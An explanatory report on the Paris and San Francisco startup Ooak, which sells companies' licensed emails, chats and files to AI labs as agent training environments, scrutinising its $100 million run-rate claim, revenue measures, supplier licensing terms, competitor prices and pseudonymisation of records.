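# Ooak's $100 million revenue run rate and the sale of company records as AI training environments

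## Ooak and its December 2026 announcement

Ooak, formerly Ooak Data, is a startup with offices in Paris and San Francisco. It licenses internal records from other companies (emails, chats, documents, code, project files) and turns them into simulated workplaces. Its customers are AI labs (companies that develop their own large AI models), which use the simulations to train and test software meant to do office work. The suppliers keep their intellectual property and receive a fee, which Ooak says is usually $50,000 to $1 million.

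On 1 December 2026, Ooak's chief executive, Pierre-Louis Vouteau, told the American business magazine Fortune that the company had passed $100 million in annual revenue run rate. This figure is the average monthly revenue of the previous two months multiplied by 12. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026), the Fortune article that broke the news, reported that Ooak would not identify its customers, citing confidentiality agreements. Ooak confirmed the milestone the same day in a post on its website, where it attributed the demand to frontier labs in the United States, the developers of the strongest models, according to *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* (Dina, 2026).

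Nearly all of this information comes from Ooak itself, including the run rate, the claim that it makes a profit on every deal, the count of about 70 suppliers and the size of its staff. The company has named no customer who could confirm a purchase. Several publications carried the story on 1 and 2 December, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it might seem. Shao got the figures from Vouteau, and Butcher (2026) got them from Vouteau in a separate call for *This startup pivoted from EdTech into AI, and just hit $100M ARR*. The other two accounts, by Dina and in Business Quarter's *OOAK commercialises corporate data for AI* (2026), print the same quotation from Vouteau, beginning "The labs have taught AI to reason". The list of investors is more reliable, since the funds and people on it could contradict a false claim.

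### Agents and the places where they practise

A chatbot answers questions, while an agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by taking many steps with software tools. Suppose forty desk lamps were due at a warehouse last week, and a purchasing manager wants to find out where they are and have the order record corrected. A chatbot could draft an email to the lamp company. An agent would have to search the inbox for the order confirmation, open the order database, compare both with the warehouse's receipts, work out that only twenty lamps arrived, write to the lamp company about the rest and enter the new delivery date. Each step depends on the results of the previous one, so an early mistake can carry through to the later steps.

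Labs can train agents for jobs like this by reinforcement learning. The model attempts the task many times, and a grader, which may be a program, another model or a checklist, scores each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that the behaviour in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. For the lamps, the grader might check whether the database now holds the right delivery date and whether the message went to the right company. If five of twenty attempts pass, the adjustment makes the behaviour in those five more likely. Labs don't have to write out the correct steps in advance, but they need a way to score attempts and a place where the model can fail without sending messages to a real company.

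That place is the training environment, a simulated workplace with data, tools, tasks and a grader. Ooak Data's *Founding ML engineer*, a 2026 job advertisement, compares it to the world of a video game, with a set of tools, a real-world dataset as the starting point, a list of tasks and an agent sent in to attempt them. In the lamp example, the tools would be a mail program and a database. The data would be the inbox, orders and receipts, restored to the same state before every attempt. A lab can also use the environment purely as a test, scoring the agent's attempts without training the model on them.

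### Why labs want records of work

Ooak Data explained its reasoning in a February 2026 essay, *The data problem in agentic AI*. A chatbot can learn from pairs of inputs and outputs, which are plentiful on the web. An agent needs trajectories, which are records of a whole piece of work, including the reasoning, each use of a tool and its result, the corrections, and the completion. People seldom publish these. Someone may post a guide to chasing late deliveries, but hardly anyone posts the nine emails and four database entries it took to resolve a particular one.

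The records also have to stay connected. In the essay's example, a chat message refers to a ticket in a task-tracking program, and the ticket refers to a document. Removing any one of them makes the other two harder to understand. Ooak Data's *Chief of staff*, another job advertisement, gives a fair picture of what an agent meets in a real office: long chat threads, half-finished documents, tickets that contradict each other, and files that only some employees may open. An agent that has practised only on tidy questions has not had to deal with these problems.

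Ooak Data cited published tests on which agents did badly. WebArena, a benchmark from 2023, sets tasks on working copies of websites; the best agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 completed 14.41% of them, compared with 78.24% for people. On tau-bench, a 2024 customer service test, leading agents succeeded in fewer than half the tasks, and their consistency fell to about 25% when they had to do the same task eight times. Those results were already old when the essay appeared, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger. It is also hard to tell from the scores why the agents failed. Ooak Data concluded that the models lacked the right training data. That may be true, but an agent that misread the screen or lost track of a long plan would also have scored badly, and more office records would not necessarily have fixed those problems.

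Like Ooak, *Data Starved* (Gebert, 2025), a set of conference slides from September, looked to company records. It called enterprise data "the next frontier" and described it as diverse, new material that people produce in the course of an organisation's operations. This is a reasonable forecast about supply, because companies hold a great deal of material that no web crawler can reach. Ooak Data has told job applicants flatly that nobody can synthesise this material, but only experiments can settle whether it makes better agents than synthetic material does.

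### From maths questions to company records

Vouteau came to the business through Visely, the British education technology company behind the maths revision platform ExamSolutions, where he was cofounder and chief operating officer around the start of 2024. He approached OpenAI about using its technology to build an AI tutor. He told Shao that OpenAI was more interested in Visely's maths content than in the tutor, and that it eventually bought the content to train its own models. In Butcher's account, which also comes from Vouteau, he approached more than one frontier lab and proposed an AI avatar, but the outcome is the same.

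Exam questions were worth buying because they came with answers. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a simple program can produce one by checking the model's answer against the key. If the key has x = 7 and the model arrives at x = 9, the program marks the attempt as a failure, and no teacher has to read the working. A lab can score a million attempts that way. Essays are harder to score because two good ones may have hardly a sentence in common, so a person or another model has to judge them.

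The sale led Vouteau to consider what else models could learn beyond the material on the internet. He reasoned that online content is a static account of what people wrote, while companies hold records of what people were trying to do and how it turned out. He gave Shao the example of an inventory order, which one can link to the records showing whether the goods reached a warehouse. A lab can then check an agent's handling of the order against the delivery record.

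Using historical outcomes to judge whether someone did the work well is a good idea, but they are a less certain guide than the answers to math problems. The right answer to a math problem is the same however someone reaches it. A sensible order, though, may never arrive because of a port strike, while a careless one may arrive on time. A grader that used only outcomes would penalize the sensible order and reward the careless one.

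Company records also differ from exam questions in that they concern people. OpenAI's *Data partnerships*, a public call for outside material, asks for data that expresses human intention, such as long pieces of writing or conversations. It rules out datasets with sensitive or personal information and material that belongs to third parties, but offers help with removing them. Unlike a bank of algebra problems, ten years of staff email would need a good deal of work to meet those terms. When Butcher raised the matter, Vouteau answered that the labs care about how people do their work and have no interest in who is doing it. That may be an accurate account of what the labs want, but it doesn't establish how thoroughly Ooak can remove identifying details from the records.

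### From records to a sale

Ooak first signs a licence, usually with a company of 50 to 500 employees, that specifies which records it may see. It extracts those records through read-only access to the tools employees use. Its software replaces names with consistent substitutes, and its staff check the result for remaining identifying details. Ooak then assembles the scattered records into workflows and adds the tools, tasks and grader that make up an environment. Before any data goes to a lab, the company supplying it inspects a sample and must approve the release. The lab pays Ooak and trains or tests its agents in the environment. According to Ooak Data, turning raw records into a finished environment takes three weeks, a third of the time it took at launch.

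### Founders, investors and targets

Vouteau founded Ooak with Thomas Aubry, the chief technology officer, and Grégoire Lamy, the chief operating officer, who has also had the title of chief product officer. Aubry was head of data at PayLead, a French financial technology company, and worked in Samsung's AI laboratory. Lamy was the first product manager at Epsor, a French firm that runs employee savings plans. According to Ooak Data, all three have worked on the company full time since December 2025, about a year before it announced the $100 million figure.

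Ooak had customers before it had outside investors. Its advertisement for a machine-learning engineer, from about the summer of 2026, mentions contracts with "the two largest AI labs in the world" and several smaller ones, and describes the company as entirely bootstrapped. The Ooak Data advertisement for a chief of staff puts the number of frontier labs under contract at three. Companies write job advertisements to impress applicants, and neither of these names a lab, but they suggest that the customers behind the December figure had been with Ooak for at least some months.

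That summer Ooak joined Y Combinator, an American programme that invests in very young companies and coaches their founders. At the end of September it closed a $3.7 million seed round, usually a startup's first substantial investment. Shao lists the investors as Y Combinator, Progressive Ventures, N1 Ventures, Transpose, Y Combinator cofounder Paul Graham and Meta board member Charlie Songhurst. Meta develops its own large AI models, but Ooak keeps its customer list secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta is a customer.

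Ooak's staff grew from three people in June to about 30 by December. The three were probably the founders, and the first hires must have followed quickly, because Ooak Data's *Founding Data engineer (CDI / Freelance)*, an advertisement from the same summer, already lists six full-time employees and five freelancers alongside them. Ooak wants to employ up to 100 people by the end of 2027. According to Business Quarter, most of the recruits will be engineers in Paris and San Francisco, and the San Francisco team will also look for more company records and help sell to the labs. Ooak says it is funding this growth from its profits.

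Ooak aims to sign 200 supplier companies by June 2027, a figure that Dina took from Ooak's French press release. In the summer, Ooak Data had a more ambitious target, telling applicants that it would acquire and anonymise more than 300 companies' data within six months, or by around the turn of the year. As of 1 December, about 70 companies had signed.

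## What a $100 million run rate shows about a company's revenue

Ooak's $100 million run rate is projected from two months of revenue, probably October and November 2026. A rate of $100 million a year is $8.33 million a month, so Ooak's revenue over the two months was about $16.7 million. The other $83.3 million is what it would earn if it kept up the same pace for ten more months. Its revenue for all of 2026 is probably well short of $100 million, since the company had only three people in June.

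### Two months multiplied by six

Annualizing two months of revenue multiplies it by six, so a single $10 million delivery adds $60 million to the run rate. If Ooak's $100 million run rate included such a delivery to a lab in late November, delaying it by a week would have reduced the run rate on 1 December to $40 million.

Suppose two companies each report a $100 million run rate based on two months of revenue. One earns $8.33 million every month. The other usually earns $3.33 million a month but also completed a $10 million order during those two months. Over a year, the first company earns $100 million and the second earns $50 million, including the large order. The second company's run rate falls to $40 million once the two-month period no longer includes that order. Ooak has not published the monthly figures that would show which company it resembles.

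The run rate can also be too low. If Ooak earned $6.67 million in October and $10 million in November, the average is still $8.33 million, but November alone would give a run rate of $120 million. A company growing that fast could earn well over $100 million in the next year. But when revenue arrives in large, irregular amounts, the run rate rises and falls, and a company is much more likely to issue a press release when its run rate passes a round number than when it falls back below it.

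Two months is a cautious choice compared with some others in the AI industry. MiniMax, a Chinese developer of large AI models, told investors in August that its ARR (annual recurring revenue) had passed $800 million. Management later acknowledged multiplying one week's revenue by 52, according to Huxiu's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on whether ARR is a sound measure for AI developers. MiniMax's accounts for the first half of the year showed revenue of $116.6 million, or about $19.4 million a month. An ARR of $800 million implies $66.7 million a month, 3.4 times as much. Revenue was growing faster, but one week wasn't enough to tell whether that pace would hold for 51 more. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave investors two versions of its figure. August's revenue multiplied by 12 came to about $1.6 billion, while the last week of August multiplied by 52 came to more than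 $2 billion, at least 25% higher.

A few unusual days can have a similar effect. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the run rate of ChatGPT's advertising business at $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a day of heavy online promotion. It is still unknown whether the higher pace will last, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

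For OpenAI as a whole, the annualised figure can be compared with an actual quarter. The company put its annualised revenue at close to $50 billion at the end of September, according to a Financial Times report covered in Digital Journal's *OpenAI revenue gap report rattles AI stocks* (2026). Its revenue from July to September was $10 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Four such quarters would total $40 billion. Growth probably explains at least part of the gap, because September was likely the strongest of the three months. But for September's revenue alone to annualise to $50 billion, it would have had to be about $4.2 billion, and the quarter's monthly average was $3.3 billion.

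### What the different revenue figures count

Run rate is one of several measures that people loosely call "revenue". An invented contract shows how much these measures can differ. In October, a data vendor signs a $3 million contract to build three environments for an AI lab. It delivers the first, priced at $1 million, in late November. By then it has paid $300,000 to the company that supplied the records and spent $450,000 on wages and computing. The lab has 60 days to pay, and the vendor has no other business. At the end of November, the vendor's figures are as follows.

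| Measure | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value | Everything the lab has agreed to buy | $3 million |
| Recognised revenue | Sales that count as earned under accounting rules, here the delivered environment | $1 million |
| Gross revenue | The full price of that environment | $1 million |
| Net revenue | The price minus the supplier's share | $700,000 |
| Profit | Revenue minus all costs | $250,000 |
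| Cash received | Money the lab has paid so far | $0 |
| Run rate | Two months' revenue multiplied by six | $6 million |
| ARR | The yearly value of contracts expected to renew | $0 |

The vendor could truthfully report a $6 million run rate before receiving a dollar from its customer.

Butcher put "$100M ARR" in the headline about Ooak, but the article refers to a run rate. ARR (annual recurring revenue) would be a better sign, because it implies that customers have contracts that renew. The measure comes from subscription software, and Huxiu gives three conditions for relying on it: customers keep renewing, switching providers is expensive, and serving one more customer costs almost nothing.

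Ooak's revenue probably does not qualify as recurring. Butcher reported that the company works mostly with one-off extracts of data and less with continuous feeds. A lab could buy its next dataset from an American competitor such as Mercor, micro1 or AfterQuery. Each new set of records must also be extracted, de-identified and assembled, although selling a finished environment to a second lab would cost little if the licence allowed it. Some labs may have agreed to buy a series of extracts, in which case part of the revenue would recur. Without evidence of such agreements, "run rate", the term Ooak uses, is the right one.

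Signed contracts also cause confusion. Founders and investors have been questioning whether AI startups clearly separate active business from contracts that have not yet produced sales (Chang, 2026, *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth*). In the invented example, that is the difference between $3 million and $1 million. Ooak described its figure as revenue, which ought to exclude undelivered work, but it has not explained whether it counts a sale when the lab signs, when the data arrives or when the lab accepts the finished environment.

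Ooak also hasn't said whether the $100 million is before or after payments to suppliers. Accounting rules generally let a company report the full price of a product it controls before the sale, while a broker that only arranges a sale reports its commission. Ooak licenses records and builds something new from them, so it would probably report the full price. In that case, some of the $16.7 million has gone, or will go, to the companies that supplied the records.

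### "Profitable on every deal"

Ooak says it is profitable on every deal, a claim that both Dina and Butcher repeated. The profit on a deal is what the lab pays minus the costs of that deal, such as the licence fee, removing identities and building the environment. It excludes costs shared across deals, such as the founders' salaries, the San Francisco office and the search for new suppliers. Shao reported that Ooak has also begun training its own small models to check whether a set of records is worth recommending to a lab. A company can make money on every deal and still lose money overall. If ten deals each made a profit of $400,000, the total would be $4 million, and shared costs of $5 million would turn that into a $1 million loss.

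The claim also depends on what Ooak counts as a deal. If a deal means a sale to a lab, the claim excludes the cost of records that Ooak has licensed but failed to sell. How costs are divided between sales matters too. A vendor that sells the same records to three labs can assign the whole licence fee to the first sale or spread it over all three, which could affect whether the first sale looks profitable.

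Ooak's small funding is better evidence about its profitability than the run rate claim is. The company has raised only $3.7 million from investors, so it could not have run large losses for long unless labs were paying in advance, suppliers were waiting for their money or someone was lending to it. Wages are also small beside the reported revenue. If each of the 30 employees costs Ooak $200,000 a year, which is probably a high estimate for a team partly in Paris, wages come to $1 million over two months, against revenue of $16.7 million. If the revenue figure is right, Ooak's profit probably depends mostly on what it pays suppliers, though computing and freelancer costs are also large unknowns.

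The public figures for supplier payments are too vague to show how much of its revenue Ooak keeps. About 70 agreements at $50,000 to $1 million each would total between $3.5 million and $70 million, or more if several suppliers had the rare data for which Ooak pays extra. Subtracting these fees from the $100 million would not give Ooak's share, because the $100 million is a projection for a whole year, while the fees are for agreements Ooak has signed since it began.

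Using the two months' revenue of $16.7 million instead doesn't help much. Ooak would have $13.2 million left after paying the lowest total and would be $53.3 million short after paying the highest. An average fee of about $238,000 would use up all the revenue. These sums are right only if Ooak paid for all 70 agreements out of two months' sales. It had contracts with labs before October, may not yet have paid every supplier, and may sell one company's records several times. Calculating a margin requires the revenue and costs of the same sales, and Ooak has published neither.

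Ooak funds its growth from its earnings. This can be sensible, but a company that does it may report almost no annual profit even if its deals are lucrative, so an investor cannot use "profitable on every deal" to forecast the company's annual profit. Fast revenue growth is not a reliable forecast of profit either. MiniMax's adjusted net loss widened to $293 million even as its revenue grew, according to Huxiu, though MiniMax has the much larger expense of developing and running its own AI models.

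### How other data vendors report revenue

The clearest figure from a similar business comes from Halluminate, a nine-person company in San Francisco that builds training environments for financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, put its run rate above the middle of the eight-figure range, so roughly $50 million or more. He said the figure was based on a quarter's revenue, counting only work already delivered and paid for, and that the company was profitable, according to Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*. Annualizing a quarter's revenue multiplies it by four, so a $10 million order would add $40 million to Halluminate's run rate, compared with $60 million to Ooak's. Wu has as much interest in how his company's figure looks as Vouteau does, but Halluminate's claim is more precise, and an accountant could test it directly.

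Micro1's run rate is much larger and harder to interpret. *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid* (Shao, 2026) reports that it had reached $500 million by August 2026, citing a TechCrunch report that relied on an unnamed person familiar with the company. That figure is gross, and much of micro1's business is supplying human specialists who produce training data and evaluate models, whom it pays out of what the labs pay. If, hypothetically, 70% of the money went to specialists, $500 million gross would be $150 million net. The real share is not public, but Sacra's *Micro1 Sells Managed Labeling Outcomes* reports that a large part of the revenue in this market goes to workers.

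Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, also reports gross revenue. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that its annualised figure from AI training has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. Ooak mainly pays for records, whereas these companies pay for hours of expert work, so it could keep quite a different share of its revenue. Once Ooak has licensed a set of records, it does not necessarily have to pay for more expert time to sell them again.

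AfterQuery looks like the closest match to Ooak, since it passed a $100 million run rate earlier in 2026. But Butcher, who reported this, did not say how many months of revenue AfterQuery had annualised or whether the figure was gross. One company could therefore be earning several times as much as the other after paying for its data.

### Checks on Ooak's figure

An investor should first ask for Ooak's revenue by month and by customer since its launch. These figures would show whether October and November were ordinary months or included one exceptional order, and how much Ooak depends on its largest customers. If all its revenue came equally from the three frontier labs it had under contract in the summer, losing one would cut the run rate by a third, or about $33 million. Such dependence seems to be common in this market. Halluminate deliberately focuses on a small group of frontier labs,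 and The Information, which published Hornstein and Weinberg's article, has also reported, based on documents, that Mercor's fast growth relies on the biggest AI companies.

Ooak's contracts would show how secure its revenue is. A lab may have committed to several purchases, or it may be free to stop buying after each one. It may also have the right to reject a finished environment or get a refund. An investor would need to read these terms alongside Ooak's rule for counting a sale, because revenue that Ooak counts on delivery is less secure if the lab still has a month to return the work.

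Next, the investor can compare the reported $16.7 million with invoices and bank statements. The amounts needn't match exactly, since some labs may pay in advance and others weeks after delivery. But if Ooak had reported $16.7 million and received only $4 million, it should be able to show invoices for the rest that the labs accept they owe. To calculate a margin, the investor would also need Ooak's payments to suppliers over the same period, matched to the records it sold.

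People outside Ooak will have to rely on filed accounts to learn its revenue, if they can get them. French companies generally file annual accounts with a commercial court registry, and those for 2026 would normally appear around the middle of 2027. These may not show Ooak's revenue, because French law lets smaller companies keep their income statements confidential. Startups that go through Y Combinator also usually have an American parent company, which would not have to publish accounts while it remained private. If an American parent signs the contracts with the labs, the French accounts might show only what the parent pays its Paris office.

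## Licensing records from companies

Ooak's profit probably depends mostly on what it pays suppliers. It negotiates each payment separately, usually between $50,000 and $1 million. Each supplier keeps its intellectual property and grants Ooak a licence to copy certain records and use them for AI training. The roughly 70 organisations that have signed include law firms, finance firms and scientific research labs, according to Shao.

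### A deal from start to finish

Ooak looks for companies with 50 to 500 employees but hasn't explained why. Smaller companies may have too few records, since people in a company of five settle much of their work by talking. A company of 5,000 has plenty of records, but its legal department could take a year to approve a licence. Micro1 accepts companies with 30 or more full-time employees and prefers several years of records, mainly in English, according to its *Monetize your company's operational data*.

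A company that applies to micro1 first completes a profile and a data manifest, which is an inventory of the records it holds. Micro1 also pays for referrals, offering $50,000 for a working company if the deal is worth up to $700,000 and 7.5% of the price on larger deals. On a $100,000 deal, the smallest micro1 advertises, the referrer would get half as much as the supplier. A company whose accountant suggests selling its records therefore has reason to ask whether the accountant would earn a fee.

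The two sides then agree which records the licence covers. Appen, another data vendor, asks suppliers to name the systems, teams, workflows and time periods (*Enterprise data to advance frontier AI*). A lighting wholesaler might license its purchasing emails, order database and warehouse receipts from 2019 to 2025, but exclude payroll, legal advice and all dealings with two customers whose contracts forbid disclosure. It would have to word these exclusions carefully, because the purchasing manager's inbox can easily contain emails about a salary dispute.

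Ooak next connects to the supplier's tools with read-only access, so it can open and copy records but cannot change or delete them. This protects the supplier's systems from accidental damage but does little to keep the records confidential.

Once Ooak has extracted the records and removed identifying details, the supplier can inspect a sample, but a small one can miss details that remain. Suppose Ooak has prepared two million messages and 2,000 of them still name a client. If the supplier reads 500 messages chosen at random, there is a 61% chance that none of them names a client. Micro1 offered an independent reviewer a 1% sample when it bid for the records of Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt American carrier, as Shao reported in September. In this example, a random 1% sample would contain 20,000 messages, about 20 of which would name a client. The supplier should ask for a random sample because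 a vendor could otherwise pick its cleanest material.

Ooak hasn't said when it pays, or whether it pays a supplier that refuses to approve the release. Among other vendors, Labelbox pays a fee at signing and later a share of the revenue from the data, according to its *Make your data productive and profitable*. Appen pays once it accepts the records. Micro1 takes up to 30 days to review them, then asks for an invoice and pays within another 30, so a supplier could wait two months after handing over its raw files. The contract should require micro1 to delete those files if it rejects them.

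### What makes records valuable

One fault at a company can leave records in four programs. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese article from 凤凰网 on the market for failed companies' chat logs, gives the example of an employee who opens a support ticket because they cannot log in to a website. Engineers discuss the cause in Slack, a workplace chat program. An email gives the solution, and GitHub, a service for storing code, has the change that fixed the problem. With all four records, a vendor can give an agent the ticket, let it investigate, and compare its fix with the one that worked. The ticket alone would not allow that comparison. Appen accordingly values connected systems considerably more than isolated exports.

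Records of failures can be as useful as records of successes. Appen reports that frontier labs most often ask for records of decisions and escalations, such as reopened tickets and rejected approvals. If a manager rejects an invoice and an employee then corrects it, the records include both the mistake and the correction, which a folder of approved invoices would not. Because records rarely give the reasons for a decision, Appen offers to have the people who did the work add explanations.

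Rare records cost more because a lab has few other places to get them. Password reset records are similar across companies, for example, but few companies have ten years of correspondence about certifying aircraft parts. Long records are also more likely to be complete, because a single quarter's email cannot cover all of an eighteen-month project. Volume matters less. Nick Heiner of Surge AI, which builds training environments, told MIT Technology Review that varied and detailed Slack conversations from one company can be more valuable than a second company's chats, emails and calendars combined. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised the magazine's October report.

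Vendors get limited help from the labs in judging which records to buy. A lab that asked for thousands of insurance claims would reveal where it wanted its models to improve, and competitors might hear of it. Vouteau told Shao that the labs "share what we need to know". Ooak can use its own small models to test records that no lab has requested. These tests are a sensible way to rule out bad purchases, but a small model may learn from records that would teach a frontier model nothing, because the larger model already does those tasks well.

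As of October, no company had released tests comparing training on real company records with training on the alternatives, according to MIT Technology Review. The labs may have run such tests privately, but suppliers have no independent way to find out what their records are worth to a lab.

### Advertised and actual prices

Micro1's partnership programme has three payment levels. The thresholds micro1 now advertises differ from those in Constantin's October article, *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (2026).

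| What the company supplies | Constantin, October 2026 | micro1's current page |
|---|---|---|
| Records that qualify for the programme | Over $100,000 | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Large datasets, or continuing work across several teams | Over $500,000 | $500,000 to $3 million |
| Highly unique, proprietary data | Over $1 million | Over $3 million |

The threshold for the top level has tripled. This may reflect growing demand, but a company that advertises a rate pays nothing until someone qualifies for it. Micro1 has committed $1 billion to buying and licensing company data over 12 months. It told the court handling Spirit's bankruptcy that it had completed more than 50 data deals in 45 days, but did not give the prices.

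Labelbox's own totals suggest that typical payments are much smaller. The company advertises $50,000 for small datasets and more than $1 million for large partnerships. It reports that it has paid out over $100 million and that over 1,000 companies license data through it. That averages roughly $100,000 per company, or less if some of the money went to individuals, from whom Labelbox also buys data.

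Brokers quote higher figures in their emails to prospective suppliers. WIRED reviewed pitches offering one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, and one mentioned a possible $2 million, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A company that gets such an email should treat the figure as an advertisement until it has a written offer. Shao found no reliable market average even for failed companies' data, because the public figures mix completed deals, unsigned proposals and advertised rates.

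The market is growing. Protege, which helps companies work out whether their data is fit to sell, handled at least $100 million of data deals in 2026 by mid-August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, according to 凤凰网.

### Closed startups and invented tasks

Failed startups are a cheaper source of records. SimpleClosure, which handles the paperwork of closing a startup, launched Asset Hub in April 2026. The service assesses a closed company's code and workplace records, removes personal information and finds a buyer, which may be an AI lab or a builder of training environments, according to SimpleClosure's *Turn your startup assets into capital*. By the launch, SimpleClosure had handled nearly 100 such deals in a year, each bringing the startup $10,000 to $100,000, index.vn reported, citing a Forbes article. By October, Asset Hub had handled more than 150 deals, and its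 competitor Sunset also had a fast-growing data resale business.

Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto startup in 2026, received about $25,000 for its code and expected around $15,000 more for its messages, documents and designs. Cielo24, a captioning company, sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and project tickets through SimpleClosure, according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. Turing, which supplies AI developers with experts and data, bought the codebases of five to ten failed startups at an average price in the tens of thousands of dollars.

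These prices are low partly because many startups close after only a few years and need the money quickly. They also have little time to sell, because the records can become unrecoverable once their software subscriptions lapse. Buyers benefit because a closed company can often license its whole history, whereas a working company usually offers a selection. The founder has no customers left to upset, although former employees and clients may still object. But few people remain to explain the records or check a sample properly.

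Micro1 pays at least $75,000 for an introduction to a defunct company if the introduction leads to a deal. That is nearly twice what Miskell expected to receive for everything, so micro1 is presumably looking for much bigger archives.

A lab can avoid using company records by paying experts to invent the work. Abundant, a San Francisco startup, builds training environments with a network of more than 500 specialists, according to its Y Combinator profile. An accountant could write up a fictional company's month-end accounts and plant one error in them, and the grader could then check for that error. The lab can request tasks that train whatever skill its model lacks, and no one's private email is at risk. Butcher suggested that invented scenarios are much less like real work. They probably do contain less clutter, since an expert writing an exercise may not think to include forty irrelevant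 emails and an out-of-date price list. Licensed records already include that clutter, but someone still has to turn them into tasks.

### Terms a supplier has to settle

An exclusive licence stops the supplier from selling the same records to anyone else. Labelbox's licences are exclusive by default. In June 2026, Google instead offered to pay some Android developers for the code behind their apps on non-exclusive terms, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). A supplier that could make two non-exclusive sales at $200,000 each would earn $100,000 less by accepting $300,000 for an exclusive one, but it can't be sure of finding the second buyer.

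Ooak mostly takes one-off extracts. Micro1 also offers continuing arrangements, which its *Refer & earn up to $25k* advertises as potentially worth $1 million or more a year. It separately offers $1 million to $2 million a year for records of work by a company's own AI agents. A continuing licence brings regular income, but it also covers messages that employees have not yet written. If employees know that a vendor will copy their chats, they may move awkward discussions to the phone, which would make the records less complete and could make the company harder to run.

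The licence should also limit who may receive the data and what they may do with it. Micro1 restricts buyers to the United States and allied countries. In its Spirit bid, it also offered to pass records only to named AI labs that had agreed to keep them confidential and not to reconnect them with real people. An ordinary supplier can ask for the same terms. If its pay includes a share of later sales, it also needs the right to inspect the vendor's accounts to check what it is owed.

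Deletion is harder to secure. Micro1 promises to delete data on an agreed schedule or on request, but a lab may have its own copy of the training environment, so a supplier should ask for deletion there too. Even then, deleting the files does not remove what a model has already learned from them. Audits are also limited. Appen keeps a log of everyone who has access to its systems, but such a log would not record what a lab's employees did with the environment after delivery.

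A leak could cost the supplier far more than the licence fee. The contract can make the vendor pay for legal claims, but even if Ooak's revenue is as high as it reports, one serious leak affecting several law firms could cost more than such a young company can pay. Suppliers should ask what insurance Ooak has and whether the contract caps its liability at the licence fee.

A company that licenses its records also risks helping to train its competitors' tools. Labelbox tells worried chief executives that the aim is not to copy their business, and that one company's records are a small part of the training material. This is reasonable for ordinary work such as chasing invoices, but less reassuring for a company with an unusual skill, because vendors pay most for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. Barring the vendor from selling to competitors would not solve the problem, since competitors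 can subscribe to the lab's finished model.

### Reasons to sell and reasons to refuse

The case for selling is that the records already exist and would otherwise earn nothing. Appen and Labelbox both do most of the technical work, so employees can carry on with their jobs. Refusing to sell may not keep AI out of the company's market either. If a dozen similar firms license their records, the labs can train their agents without this company's data, and it will face the same new tools without having earned a fee.

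The case against licensing is that the fee is usually small compared with the value of the business, and the supplier cannot take the data back. Business Quarter notes that records may contain clients' confidential information or third parties' material, a particular problem for professional firms. The chief executive of Warmly, an AI startup, turned down an offer of up to $300,000 from Mercor for its chats, code history, documents and meeting transcripts. The offer came eight days after Warmly announced that the software company HubSpot was buying it. The chief executive also refused several similar approaches, according to 凤凰网.

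### A 200-person firm and a $300,000 offer

Suppose a firm with 200 employees maintains refrigeration equipment for supermarkets. The figures here are invented. A vendor offers it $300,000 for a one-off, non-exclusive licence to eight years of emails, chats, orders and repair tickets. The firm's contracts with supermarkets forbid it to pass on their correspondence, so it excludes those emails, and the vendor lowers the offer to $240,000. Legal advice costs $25,000. Employees spend 300 hours choosing records and checking the sample, which costs another $24,000 at $80 an hour. The firm is left with $191,000 before tax.

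Its largest client might still object, because the repair tickets describe faults in its shops. Losing that client would cost the firm $2 million in profit over the next few years. If the chance that the sale drives the client away is above about 9.6%, the expected loss exceeds the $191,000. The managers put the chance at 6%, which makes the expected loss $120,000 and reduces the value of the deal to $71,000.

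They also worry that an agent trained on the repair tickets will help supermarkets diagnose faults themselves. If this cost the firm $50,000 a year for four years, the $200,000 loss would wipe out the gain. But they should count only losses the sale would cause. If other maintenance firms are licensing similar tickets, supermarkets will probably get such an agent anyway.

The firm could instead offer only its internal purchasing, warehouse and accounting records. The vendor would pay $150,000 for these, and costs would fall to $35,000, leaving $115,000. With no repair tickets in the data, the managers put the chance of losing the client at 1%, an expected loss of $20,000. The smaller licence is worth $95,000, or $24,000 more than the larger one, even before counting any harm from the diagnostic tool. These results depend heavily on the managers' guesses. If the chance of losing the client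 were 2% with the larger licence and 1% with the smaller, the larger one would be worth $151,000, more than the smaller.

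## Removing identities from emails, chats and files

A supplier that licenses its records risks much less if nobody can recognise its staff and clients in them. Ooak calls its processing anonymisation, which means changing records until nobody can reasonably work out who they are about. The part it has described most fully is pseudonymisation, which replaces each identifier with a consistent substitute. This keeps records about the same person linked, so an agent can follow a decision from an email to a ticket to a file. The links also make the person easier to identify, and the law may still treat such records as personal data.

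### Three records about one late delivery

Suppose a lighting wholesaler with 200 employees licenses an email, a project ticket and a spreadsheet about a late delivery. Ooak hasn't published its exact rules, so these details are hypothetical, but the order of the steps follows Shao's account.

| Record | Original | After processing |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 14 March 2023, Marta Keller to Tom Reyes: Halden sent 20 of the 40 lamps, please open a ticket | 13 December 2022, Anna Brandt to Paul Weiss: Norvik sent 20 of the 40 lamps, please open a ticket |
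| Project ticket | Opened 15 March by treyes: MK to call Halden | Opened 14 December by pweiss: AB to call Norvik |
| File metadata | halden_claim_MK.xlsx, author Marta Keller, saved 17 March | norvik_claim_AB.xlsx, author Anna Brandt, saved 16 December |

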